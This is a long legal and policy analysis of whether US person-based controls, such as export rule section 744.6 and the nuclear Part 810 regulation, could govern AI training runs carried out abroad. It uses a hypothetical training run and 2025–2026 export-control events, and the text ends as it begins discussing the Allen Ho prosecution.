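# Controls on Nationals' Activities Abroad and Whether They Could Reach Offshore AI Training

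## Laws that follow people instead of territory

Extraterritorial laws apply to conduct outside a country's borders. Some bind the country's own citizens and companies wherever they are. The United States taxes its citizens on income from anywhere in the world, punishes citizens who commit treason overseas, and bars Americans living in third countries from most dealings with Cuba. Other such US laws cover advanced chips, investment, bribery and help to foreign nuclear programs. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and China have similar laws.

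Artificial intelligence may give such laws a new use. Training an AI model means running a very large computation, often on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, that adjusts the model's internal values until the model performs well. Some proposals would regulate training itself. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sketches US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced work.

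A rule about a finished product applies to anyone who sells into the market. The EU's AI Act works partly this way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a recital that extends the Act to providers abroad whose systems' output is meant for use in the Union. A rule about training is easier to avoid by moving abroad. If Congress limited the speed of training runs only inside the United States, a US developer could carry out the same run in another country with the same staff, free of the limit. A product rule might not cover the resulting model either, because the developer might keep it for its own research and never sell it. Any purely domestic rule therefore leaves a gap for offshore training runs, in which a model is trained on computers outside the home country of the developer that controls the work.

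Moving a training run abroad is practical. Answering users' queries works better close to the users, but training is far less tied to a location, as the Washington think tank Brookings points out in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Other governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies to attract the business. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Data center professionals quoted in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, said that many Chinese AI companies now train in overseas data centers and run the finished models at home.

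Those companies went abroad for chips that they could not import, so their example shows that developers can relocate training, but not whether a safety rule would make them do so. OpenAI has warned that it would. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which is sceptical of the argument, reports that the company predicted "regulatory arbitrage" would move AI development to places with little oversight. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making that prediction, but if developers would leave to escape a rule, that is a reason to write one that still applies to them abroad.

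### The grounds on which a state claims power

Under international law, a state needs some real link to the conduct it wants to regulate. The two oldest links come from the idea of a state as having a territory and a population, as the international lawyer Oxman (2007) explains in *Jurisdiction of States*.

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's power over conduct on its soil, whoever carries it out. Only part of the conduct needs to happen there. In Oxman's example, a person in one country uses the mail or electronic messages to defraud people in another, and both countries may claim the case. This matters for offshore training because a developer may run the computers in one country and make the decisions in another.

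Nationality jurisdiction is a state's power over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The usual justification is that nationals owe their state obedience even when abroad. Other countries widely accept and use nationality jurisdiction, according to the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for US judges. According to the guide, the US Supreme Court qualified this power in 1941, saying the United States may govern its citizens in foreign countries when it does not infringe the rights of other nations or their nationals.

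A person's nationality is usually clear, but a company's can be contested. Many common law countries look to the place of incorporation, many civil law countries look to the company's seat, and for some purposes a state may look to where the controlling owners are. The last test causes the most friction because a subsidiary organized abroad is also a national of the country that chartered it. Oxman recounts that European and Latin American governments protested when the United States tried to impose its export restrictions on the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

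A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has substantial harmful effects inside its borders. US courts have relied on this ground in antitrust cases since the 1940s, against foreign companies whose agreements abroad distorted the American market. It fits a training rule poorly because training a model does not by itself injure anyone in another country. The harm comes later, if at all, when someone steals, releases or misuses the model. A legislature could argue that the risk itself counts as an effect, but Oxman notes that even economic effects are a controversial basis, because activity in one country can have them almost everywhere. That objection would be stronger against a rule based on harm that has not yet occurred.

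Three further grounds for jurisdiction cover attacks on a state's security or essential functions (such as espionage and counterfeiting), crimes against its nationals, and a short list of universally condemned crimes, including piracy and genocide. An ordinary commercial training run resembles none of these.

The main objection of principle to laws with foreign reach is also weaker against jurisdiction based on nationality than against jurisdiction based on effects. Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, argues that a state violates other peoples' right to self-determination when it imposes rules on them that they never accepted, and he thinks much antitrust and data regulation does this. He exempts laws that a state applies to its own citizens abroad, provided that they keep their full political rights at home. An American engineer overseas can vote for the Congress that regulates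 her, but her Kenyan colleague cannot, so on Criddle's view a US duty that bound him directly would need another justification, such as a treaty that his country had joined.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules, its power to judge breaches in court, and its power to compel obedience by arrest, seizure or inspection. A state can make rules for conduct abroad on any of the grounds above, but its power to compel obedience is mainly territorial, so a lawful claim to regulate that conduct does not include a right to enter another country and stop it.

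The classic illustration is the collision between the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas on August 2, 1926. The *Lotus* cut the *Boz-Kourt* in two, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey took no action against the French ship at sea, but when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

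The court ruled for Turkey in 1927. In a passage excerpted in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, it held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless some rule permits it. But a state's courts may hear cases at home about acts that took place elsewhere. Later treaties did not adopt the result for collisions at sea, but the distinction between hearing cases at home and exercising power abroad survives.

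In practice, the distinction leaves the home state with more power over offshore training than one might expect. US officials could not inspect a foreign data center or question its staff there without the host government's consent. They could, however, fine the parent company, seize its assets in the United States, demand records from its head office, and prosecute an engineer who came home. They would have considerable leverage over a developer with its headquarters, its money and most of its customers in the United States, but very little over an engineer who has settled abroad for good and has no property or family at home.

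The host state keeps its own territorial power, so its rules may clash with the home state's. An engineer can obey both by holding back if the host merely permits what her home state forbids, but not if the host requires it. Such a conflict could arise at data centers, because host governments may have legal authority to make companies disclose data or change their operations, as Brookings notes. Oxman records the argument that the territorial state should generally take priority in these conflicts, though states have never settled on a fixed order.

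US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so Congress would need to state in the text that any duty on AI training applies abroad.

### Controls on items and controls on persons

Governments have two main tools for influencing what happens abroad. Item-based controls apply to goods, software or technology even after they cross borders. Person-based controls apply based on who is acting, regardless of where they act or what goods are involved.

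US restrictions on Nvidia's best AI chips are an example of an item-based control. The United States bars their export to China, even after they have been shipped to another country. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with conspiring to divert servers containing these chips to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. The defendants have not been convicted, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

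The control does not cover remote use. A Chinese developer can rent the same chips in a Malaysian data center without moving anything across a border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, built its powers around the movement of physical goods, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that it was unclear whether the bureau could police cloud computing deals at all. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau that power. The bill was still pending in the Senate in mid-November.

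The Cuban embargo is a person-based control. Its regulations cover any US citizen or resident "wherever located", as well as companies organized under US law. An American who lives in Madrid and works for a Spanish firm would break US law by selling a Spanish machine to a hotel in Havana without a US license, even though the sale involved no American goods and took place entirely outside the United States. A Spanish colleague who made the same sale would not break US law.

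Many US rules of this type apply to a "US person". The wording varies by rule, but the term broadly covers US citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States.

Item-based controls give Washington a say over where chips go, but that say may shrink as other countries find substitutes. Washington's other way to influence a foreign data center is through its operator, if the operator is American. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, found that 52 percent of them, by value, did not use US operators, and concluded that the United States had few regulatory backups to export controls for this share. A person-based duty would apply regardless of who made the chips or runs the data center, but it would depend on the developer and its staff, and a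 developer can change its staff.

### Denying help and governing one's own firms

Most person-based controls on trade and technology aim to deny something to a foreign adversary. Examples include the Cuban embargo and the US rules that keep Americans from supporting chip production in China. The state tells its people to stay away from a particular customer or project to make the project fail or at least slow down.

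A duty on AI training would have a different purpose, because the project would belong to the state's own company and the state might well want it to succeed. The duty would allow the work but set conditions on it, perhaps requiring tests before the next stage or limiting its speed. This changes what an enforcer has to prove. When a sale is forbidden, the deal itself is usually the offense, and it leaves an invoice and a shipping record. Showing that a developer skipped the proper tests halfway through a training run would depend on logs, internal messages and engineering judgment, and much of that evidence would be in a building that US inspectors have no right to enter.

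Closer parallels exist outside trade controls. Title VII, the main US law against workplace discrimination, counts a US citizen working in a foreign country as an employee, so employers' duties toward their staff extend abroad. The PROTECT Act makes it a crime for a US citizen or permanent resident to travel abroad and have illicit sexual conduct with a minor. Neither law is aimed at a rival state. Both show that nationality jurisdiction can support rules on how a country's own people behave overseas, though neither requires the government to supervise a complicated technical project while it is under way.

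### The example run

This section tests each law against the same hypothetical case. An AI developer organized in Delaware has a wholly owned subsidiary in a friendly host country, where it trains a new model in a data center leased from a local company. The run takes 10^27 computing operations, which would take about 116 days on 100,000 chips each sustaining 10^15 operations a second. Forty engineers work on site, and six managers in California approve each stage before the next one begins.

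| In the example run | Strongest US claim to regulate |
|---|---|
| Delaware developer | Nationality, through incorporation |
| Wholly owned subsidiary in the host country | Control by a US parent, a claim that other states often resist |
| Local company that owns the data center | None based on territory or nationality |
| 22 engineers who are US citizens | Nationality |
| 3 engineers who are US permanent residents | Residence, which many US rules treat like citizenship |
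| 15 other engineers | None based on territory or nationality |
| 6 managers in California | Territory, whatever passports they hold |

Under the broad definition, the developer, 25 of the engineers and all six managers are US persons. The subsidiary is not, because it is organized under foreign law, but a branch office of the developer in the host country would have been. The other 15 engineers would become US persons during any visit to California.

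The United States has its strongest claim to jurisdiction over the training run through the managers, because they make their decisions on American soil. But the developer could easily move them. If it sent all six to the host country, the United States would lose its territorial claim over their approvals, and its law could then reach only those who were citizens or permanent residents.

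## US export rules on what Americans may do abroad

The United States already requires its citizens and companies to get a license before they do work abroad that could help another country build certain weapons or that supports certain foreign intelligence services. The requirement is in section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Most of those regulations control items, but section 744.6 controls what Americans do, so it applies even if no American goods are involved.

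BIS has gradually extended the rule toward civilian technology. In 2022 it told Americans they needed a license to supply or service advanced chip plants in China. In 2025 it warned that helping to train AI models for Chinese customers might require one too. That warning is the closest thing in US export law to a control on Americans who work on offshore training runs, though it covers far fewer of them than it first appears to.

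### Whom section 744.6 binds

For section 744.6, BIS uses the broad definition of a US person and adds people with certain protected status, such as refugees. The definition does not cover foreign subsidiaries. Congress did include them in another part of the same statute, which restricts Americans from joining foreign boycotts. The definitions for that part, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, cover any foreign subsidiary that a US company controls in fact. The boycott rules would therefore bind the developer's subsidiary in the example run, but section 744.6 does not.

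The purposes that trigger the rule appear in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. In August 2026 there were five:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in a list of exempt countries;
- missiles in listed countries, including drones, if they can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers;
- chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world;
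- whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons, outside a group of countries that coordinate their controls on such goods;
- military-intelligence activities and organizations in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and countries that the United States embargoes or regards as supporters of terrorism.

An American may not "support" any of these without a license. Support includes shipping a foreign-made item between two foreign countries, handing it over within one, or arranging the shipment, when the American knows the item is meant for a listed purpose. The broadest part of the definition covers "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit the purpose, and its examples include financing, storage and negotiation. An American bookkeeper at a missile factory in Pakistan would probably need a license, even though she does no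 work on the missiles.

Knowledge is also defined broadly. A person knows something if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, and BIS may infer that awareness if she deliberately avoided the facts. The government therefore does not have to prove that she was certain, or that her work made any difference to the weapon.

BIS can also notify people that a particular activity needs a license, by letter to one company or by a notice to everyone in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If officials give notice orally, they must confirm it in writing within two working days. People who receive no notice must still follow the general rule. Some activities fall outside section 744.6 because another department already licenses them. The Energy Department, for instance, handles help to foreign civilian nuclear programs.

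Approval is unlikely. BIS must refuse a license if the support would make a material contribution to one of the listed weapons, and it presumes it will refuse applications involving military intelligence. These standards suit a rule meant to deny help, but would not suit a duty that lets training continue under conditions.

A person who willfully breaks the rule faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls. Without proof of willfulness, BIS can impose a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. It can also bar the offender from exporting. The law also covers people who approve or induce a violation, so managers at headquarters could be liable for work their staff did overseas.

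The civil fine can be very large when it is based on the value of a large sale. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the deals in question, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A developer that trains a model for itself makes no sale, so lawyers could argue over whether the data center lease counts as the transaction. If it did not, the fixed-sum fine would be trivial compared with the cost of the training run.

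### Chip engineers after October 2022

The idea of licensing what Americans do, as well as what they ship, goes back decades to the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. For most of that time, the rules concerned people whose work had some visible connection to a weapon. On October 7, 2022, BIS used its notice power to tell all US persons at once that work on advanced chips in China could involve support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS (2023) later explained that such chips are critical for developing these weapons and that China's policy of "Military-Civil Fusion" deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military programs.

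The notice now covers China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Without a license, Americans may not supply or service uncontrolled foreign items for use at a plant in these countries that makes advanced chips. For certain categories of chipmaking equipment and materials, the ban applies even if Americans do not know whether the plant's chips are advanced. For the most sensitive machines, it applies whatever the purpose.

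Under the general rule, the government must show that an engineer knew her work might assist a weapon, but under the notice it only needs to show that she knew the plant made advanced chips, which an engineer working there would almost certainly know. BIS made this change without needing a new power from Congress, by announcing that an entire civilian activity in certain countries might support a purpose already on the list.

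The Dutch equipment maker ASML reacted within days, telling its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American suppliers Lam Research and KLA had withdrawn staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of memory chips. Such withdrawals matter because, as BIS has noted, suppliers usually keep people on site to help run the machines.

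The effect on Americans employed by Chinese companies is harder to establish. The Journal went through company filings and websites in October 2022 and found at least 43 senior executives with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. This is a count of prominent people the rule might affect and doesn't measure how many left. A false claim spread widely on Twitter that month that every American executive and engineer in China's chip industry had resigned overnight. Gerald Yin, for example, an American who had founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, went on running the company. In 2025 the press reported that AMEC now listed him as a Chinese national, which suggests that he gave up his US citizenship to stay with the company.

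These cases show that the rule forced some people to make a choice, but not how many. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of the departures or their effect on Chinese chipmakers. It would also be hard to separate the effect of losing staff from that of losing equipment, because BIS restricted both on the same day.

The rule also restricted people whom BIS had little reason to stop. An American ASML employee could not service a machine that her Dutch colleagues could still legally service. One commenter told BIS that no ally had given its own citizens a similar notice. BIS did not dispute this, and replied that it had revised the rule to avoid unduly undermining Americans' ability to work for companies from the United States and close allies.

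Since November 2023, when the October revision took effect, the chip notice has exempted people who work for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, unless owners from China or another arms-embargoed country hold a majority of the company. The exemption depends on the employer, so an American freelancer may service a machine for an allied company but needs a license to do the same work for a Chinese one. The notice covers people who authorize a shipment, deliver the goods or service them, but not clerical staff and others who only carry out a decision.

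The exclusion does little to weaken a rule meant to keep help from a rival, because an American supplier is itself a US person and still needs a license, and an allied supplier answers to its own government. A duty on AI training could not have the same exclusion, because the Americans it most needed to bind would be those working for American developers. If the duty exempted them and bound only the company, it would fail whenever a foreign subsidiary did the work.

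The enforcement record adds little evidence. The major cases that Miller & Chevalier describe from 2025 and the first half of 2026 concern goods and software, including a $140 million combined penalty against the design-software company Cadence and one of about $36 million against the German manufacturer Bosch. The companies that withdrew immediately in 2022 had large legal departments and acted before any prosecution. AI developers also have large legal departments, so the threat of prosecution might work on them too. It would probably work less well on an individual American who had settled in China and joined a company with no business in the United States.

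### Training models for Chinese customers

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set worldwide license terms for advanced chips and some AI models. In a policy statement on AI training issued the same day, BIS (2025) said it had determined that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence and weapons work in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

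The statement covers exports of chips to data center companies, changes in how chips already abroad are used, and the activities of US persons. An American may need a license to provide support, or to perform any contract, service or employment, if she knows it may assist the training of AI models for a party headquartered in one of those countries. On its own, this seems to cover an American who maintains servers in Malaysia for a Chinese tenant.

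Earlier in its text, the statement also limits the license requirement to cases where there is knowledge that the model itself will be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military-intelligence purpose or organization. If the Chinese tenant is training a shopping assistant, the American technician needs no license, even though she knows who the customer is and what the servers are doing. She would need one if she learned that the customer was building the model for the Intelligence Bureau of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department.

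BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines military intelligence narrowly, covering only the intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of the armed services or a national guard. An ordinary army unit would therefore not count, and China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, seems not to count either.

Congress amended the statute in December 2022 so that BIS could extend controls on US persons to foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". The earlier text had covered only military intelligence. In its 2024 proposal, *End Use and End User Based Export Controls*, BIS sought to use this power. Americans would have needed a license to support defined military users, military production and intelligence agencies more broadly. BIS had not adopted the change by August 2026, when section 744.6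 still covered only military intelligence. The proposal would have extended that section to Americans who help train a model for an ordinary branch of the Chinese army, though such work may already break other rules.

The policy statement also has no compute threshold. It covers a small model built for Chinese military intelligence but not the largest commercial model. The statement defines training as feeding a model large amounts of data while adjusting it to perform better, and does not mention running a finished model for users.

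BIS relied on a different threat for foreign companies. If they train models that could support the listed purposes for Chinese parties, BIS may put them on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties whose suppliers need a license, even if they have broken no US law. Because listing could restrict access to goods, the threat can influence people who are not US persons, and a data center operator that depends on American chips would take it seriously.

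### Whether the statute could cover training itself

BIS could remove the weapons condition for Chinese customers, as it did for chips in its 2022 notice. It would publish a notice that training models above some size for companies headquartered in China could involve support for weapons, and an American who helped would then need a license whatever the model was for. BIS has already found that access to chips for training can enable weapons uses, though critics could object that most large models have nothing to do with weapons.

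The rules are much harder to apply to an American developer training its own commercial language model in a friendly country, because that work is not on the statute's closed list of activities that the President may control when Americans carry them out. According to the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, those activities must relate to specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services.

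The list might still apply to some offshore runs. For example, if the host country's security service commissioned the model, the run could relate to a foreign security service, a category the statute does not limit to hostile countries. BIS would need to write a new regulation to cover such a run, because the current one applies only to the military intelligence of certain countries.

A more ambitious argument would rely on biological weapons, which the regulation covers worldwide. The statute's licensing section requires a license for activities that "may support" the development of such weapons. If a developer knew that its model could help people make a pathogen, BIS could argue that training it counted as support. But on that reasoning, the publisher of a microbiology textbook might need a license too. The developer would also have a strong reply based on the word "specific", because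 it would not be contributing to any particular weapon or helping anyone who was trying to build one.

Even if BIS won that argument, its licensing power would be poorly suited to making a developer test its model before continuing. The statute requires the Commerce Department to deny a license if the activity would make a material contribution to a listed weapon. To let the developer continue after testing, BIS would have to find the risk serious enough to require a license but not serious enough to require a denial. The statute also allows any other action necessary to carry it out, but a court would probably not let BIS use that clause to add a subject that Congress had left off the list.

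The cleaner solution is for Congress to amend the statute. The amendment would add the training of AI models above a stated compute threshold to both of the statute's lists, and replace mandatory denial with a standard that allows conditional approval. Adding AI training to the lists could take very little text. The 2022 amendment added foreign security services and ordinary military services by inserting only a couple of words.

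The statute already applies to US persons "wherever located", the kind of clear language that overcomes the presumption against extraterritoriality. It lets BIS attach conditions to licenses and demand records from anyone subject to the rules. It also allows investigations outside the United States, but only "consistent with applicable law", so inspectors would need the host country's consent to enter a data center.

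Using the existing licensing system would have drawbacks. BIS would have to evaluate tests and training plans, which takes different skills from judging whether a shipment might reach a weapons program. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS's license processing slowed between early 2025 and mid-2026, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. A delay of several months would matter to a developer that needed approval between stages of a single training run.

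### The June 2026 orders to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used another means to control an AI developer's activities. He signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied to access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

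Anthropic said it could not screen out foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The full requirement still applied to Fable 5.

The order was item-based and restricted foreigners' access to a particular product. Section 744.6 does almost the reverse, restricting Americans but not foreigners. Under the order, a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a license to use the models, while an American colleague there did not. Section 744.6, however, treats both as US persons because both are in the United States.

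Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule that lets BIS require a license where goods or technology might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considered both uses new. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces). It had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The sponsors of the pending Remote Access Security Act also seem to have thought BIS lacked power over remote use.

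Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on June 23 to have the order canceled (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion had built its legal software on Fable 5 and claimed in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Among other claims, it argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that also supports section 744.6.

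Commerce lifted the restrictions before a court could settle the point. Anthropic announced the change on June 30, 18 days after the first letter (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick wrote in a post that BIS had evaluated the risk of diversion and that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government (MeriTalk, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, 2026).

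That left Legion asking a court to cancel an order that no longer existed. US courts usually dismiss such claims as moot unless the government seems likely to repeat what it did. The court in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears never to have ruled on whether the order was legal.

An order of this kind could still affect offshore training, because it applies to the people whom a person-based control misses. To train a model abroad, an American developer normally has to send its code and methods there and share them with local staff. Under the statute, sending technology out of the United States is an export, and releasing it to a foreigner abroad is a reexport. If BIS required a license for a developer's training code, the example run would look like this:

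| In the example run | Section 744.6 as it stands | A license order on the developer's training code |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware developer | Binds it, but the run serves no listed purpose | License needed to send the code abroad |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Does not bind it | License needed before it receives the code |
| 25 engineers who are US persons | Binds them, but the run serves no listed purpose | May see the code, but may not take it abroad without a license |
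| 15 other engineers | Binds them only while they are in the United States | License needed before they see the code |
| 6 managers in California | Binds them, but the run serves no listed purpose | Liable if they approve an unlicensed transfer |

BIS could attach conditions to such a license, including tests before each stage of the run. The developer could respond by doing the important work outside the United States from the start. Code that its foreign staff wrote abroad, without controlled American technology, might not be subject to US export law. BIS would then need a rule that applied to the American engineers themselves, and the current list of purposes does not provide one.

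## US licensing of help to foreign nuclear programs

The United States has regulated Americans' own work on foreign nuclear programs since 1954. Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to help produce certain nuclear materials abroad unless the Energy Secretary authorizes the work or a nuclear cooperation agreement with the other country specifically allows it. The Energy Department carries out the section through a regulation called Part 810. Unlike section 744.6, Part 810 applies to peaceful projects in friendly countries, so the government can set conditions on work it wants to succeed, as it would with AI training.

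### Work that counts as assistance

The law defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium with more than 0.711 percent uranium-235, the share found in natural uranium. This definition extends the controls to nearly all civilian nuclear power, because reactors that burn uranium also produce plutonium. When the Energy Department rewrote Part 810 in 2015, a commenter asked it to exempt light water reactors, the most common type, because their main purpose is to generate electricity. The department refused, according to the law firm Steptoe (2015).

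The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines assistance as "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services" and anything else the Secretary decides to include. An American engineer who taught unpublished reactor design methods to a foreign utility's staff would be giving assistance even if she brought no documents and had learned the methods in France. Industry asked the department in 2015 to cover only technology of US origin, but the department declined.

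The licensing requirement also covers indirect help, and companies have struggled to tell how far that extends. *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found it unclear which marketing activities needed permission. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Energy Department granted seven authorizations between 2017 and 2019 for US companies to hold civil nuclear discussions, including marketing, with Saudi Arabia.

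Part 810 exempts the transfer of public information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The department regards most academic work as exempt, but not companies' proprietary development. An American may also share controlled technology with US permanent residents and refugees with protected status.

A company under US jurisdiction is responsible for its foreign subsidiaries, licensees and contractors to the extent that it controls them. The department judges control from the facts of each activity and has declined to define it by ownership or voting rights. This fills a gap left by section 744.6, which does not bind foreign subsidiaries. Because the parent company is responsible for the work, the United States has less need to claim direct jurisdiction over a company chartered in another country. Some US sanctions programs hold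 parent companies liable in a similar way.

### The list of approved destinations

Most commercial reactor work needs no application if the destination is on a list in the appendix to Part 810. The company must report the work to the Energy Department within 30 days of starting. It must state what it is doing, where and for whom, and confirm that the recipient has agreed not to pass the technology to certain other destinations without the department's approval. Its employees do not have to file their own reports.

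For destinations not on the list, the company needs a "specific authorization", which the Secretary grants case by case. Some activities always need one, even in Britain or Canada. They include enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two main routes to bomb material.

Until 2015 the department listed the countries where work required an application and allowed ordinary reactor work everywhere else. It then switched to listing the countries where ordinary reactor work needs no application, which moved dozens of others, many of them in Central and South America, into the group that requires case-by-case approval.

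Thailand signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in January 2025, and it took effect that July. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright added Thailand to the list, bringing the total to 51 destinations, the Department of Energy (2026) announced. Companies with pending applications for ordinary reactor work there could withdraw them, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List* (2026). A cooperation agreement is necessary for listing but not sufficient. China and Russia have agreements but are not listed, because the list excludes countries that raise other policy or security concerns for the US government.

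The Secretary of Energy can also approve countries without public consultation. Secretary Wright approved the Philippines and Singapore in September 2025, and the department amended the regulation in November without inviting comments. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) explained that comments could not change a decision already in effect. A list of approved countries for AI training could grow just as quickly, and governments that wanted data centers would have a reason to lobby to be added.

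Part 810 has quicker routes for safety work. Americans may help with a radiological emergency abroad if other help is unavailable and the department, after advance notice, does not object within 48 hours. To give routine safety advice to reactors under international inspection, they need written approval, for which the regulation sets a 45-day period. A licensing rule for AI training would need a similar exception, or it could delay engineers a developer sends to fix a dangerous model.

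### Getting a specific authorization

The Secretary of Energy approves an application if the activity "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the Secretary consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For China and Russia, the Director of National Intelligence also reviews the application.

The regulation lists ten factors, several of which concern the other country's promises, such as whether it has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, complies with it, and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others concern the help, including how much it would add to what the country can already do and whether another supplier would provide it anyway. The Secretary may also weigh US political and economic interests.

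Approval usually comes with conditions. GAO examined 72 authorizations for technology exports between 2008 and 2013, excluding those for foreign nationals in the United States. Four conditions each appeared in all but two of the authorizations: peaceful use, US permission before any re-export, regular reports to the Energy Department, and approval before the exporter shared the technology with anyone new. The Energy Secretary can suspend or revoke an authorization if the company files a false report, or if the work later turns out to harm US interests. These powers would suit AI training better than the export statute's mandatory denials.

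The main drawback is delay. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2020, the Secretary approved 15 applications and denied four, while applicants withdrew ten. Approvals took an average of nine months after the application was complete, according to the Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2021). The previous year's average was also nine months, but *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2020) put it at six without three Chinese cases that had waited for a new US policy. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which lobbies for the American industry, says that other leading supplier countries take five weeks to three months.

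Most of the worst delays come from waiting for foreign governments to promise in writing that they will use the technology peacefully. The executive order *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (May 2025) requires decisions within 30 days of a complete application. That limit excludes time spent waiting for the State Department or for foreign assurances, so companies may still wait months. The example training run would last about 116 days, less than half of the nine-month average.

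### Penalties and enforcement

A willful violation carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The department can also impose a civil penalty, which was $127,973 per violation in the 2025 text, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

Because the fine accrues daily, a developer could be fined about $14.8 million for one continuing violation over an unauthorized training run of 116 days, far more than the $300,000 fixed sum in the export statute. If the 100,000 chips rented for $2 an hour each, the computing alone would cost about $557 million, and the fine would add less than 3 percent.

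GAO reported that the department had never revoked an authorization or taken other formal action over a violation. Between 2008 and 2013 companies disclosed at least 11 violations, which officials handled privately. Most involved giving Indian or Chinese nationals access to technology. Two people worked full time on authorizations, and the office closely analyzed fewer than a tenth of the reports it received. Officials were unsure whether they had the power to impose civil penalties, and the regulation had no section on them until January 2023.

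### The prosecution of Allen Ho

Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalized US citizen, lived partly in Delaware and partly in China. He consulted for China General Nuclear Power Company, China's largest nuclear power firm, which is state-owned, and ran his own company from his home in Wilmington.

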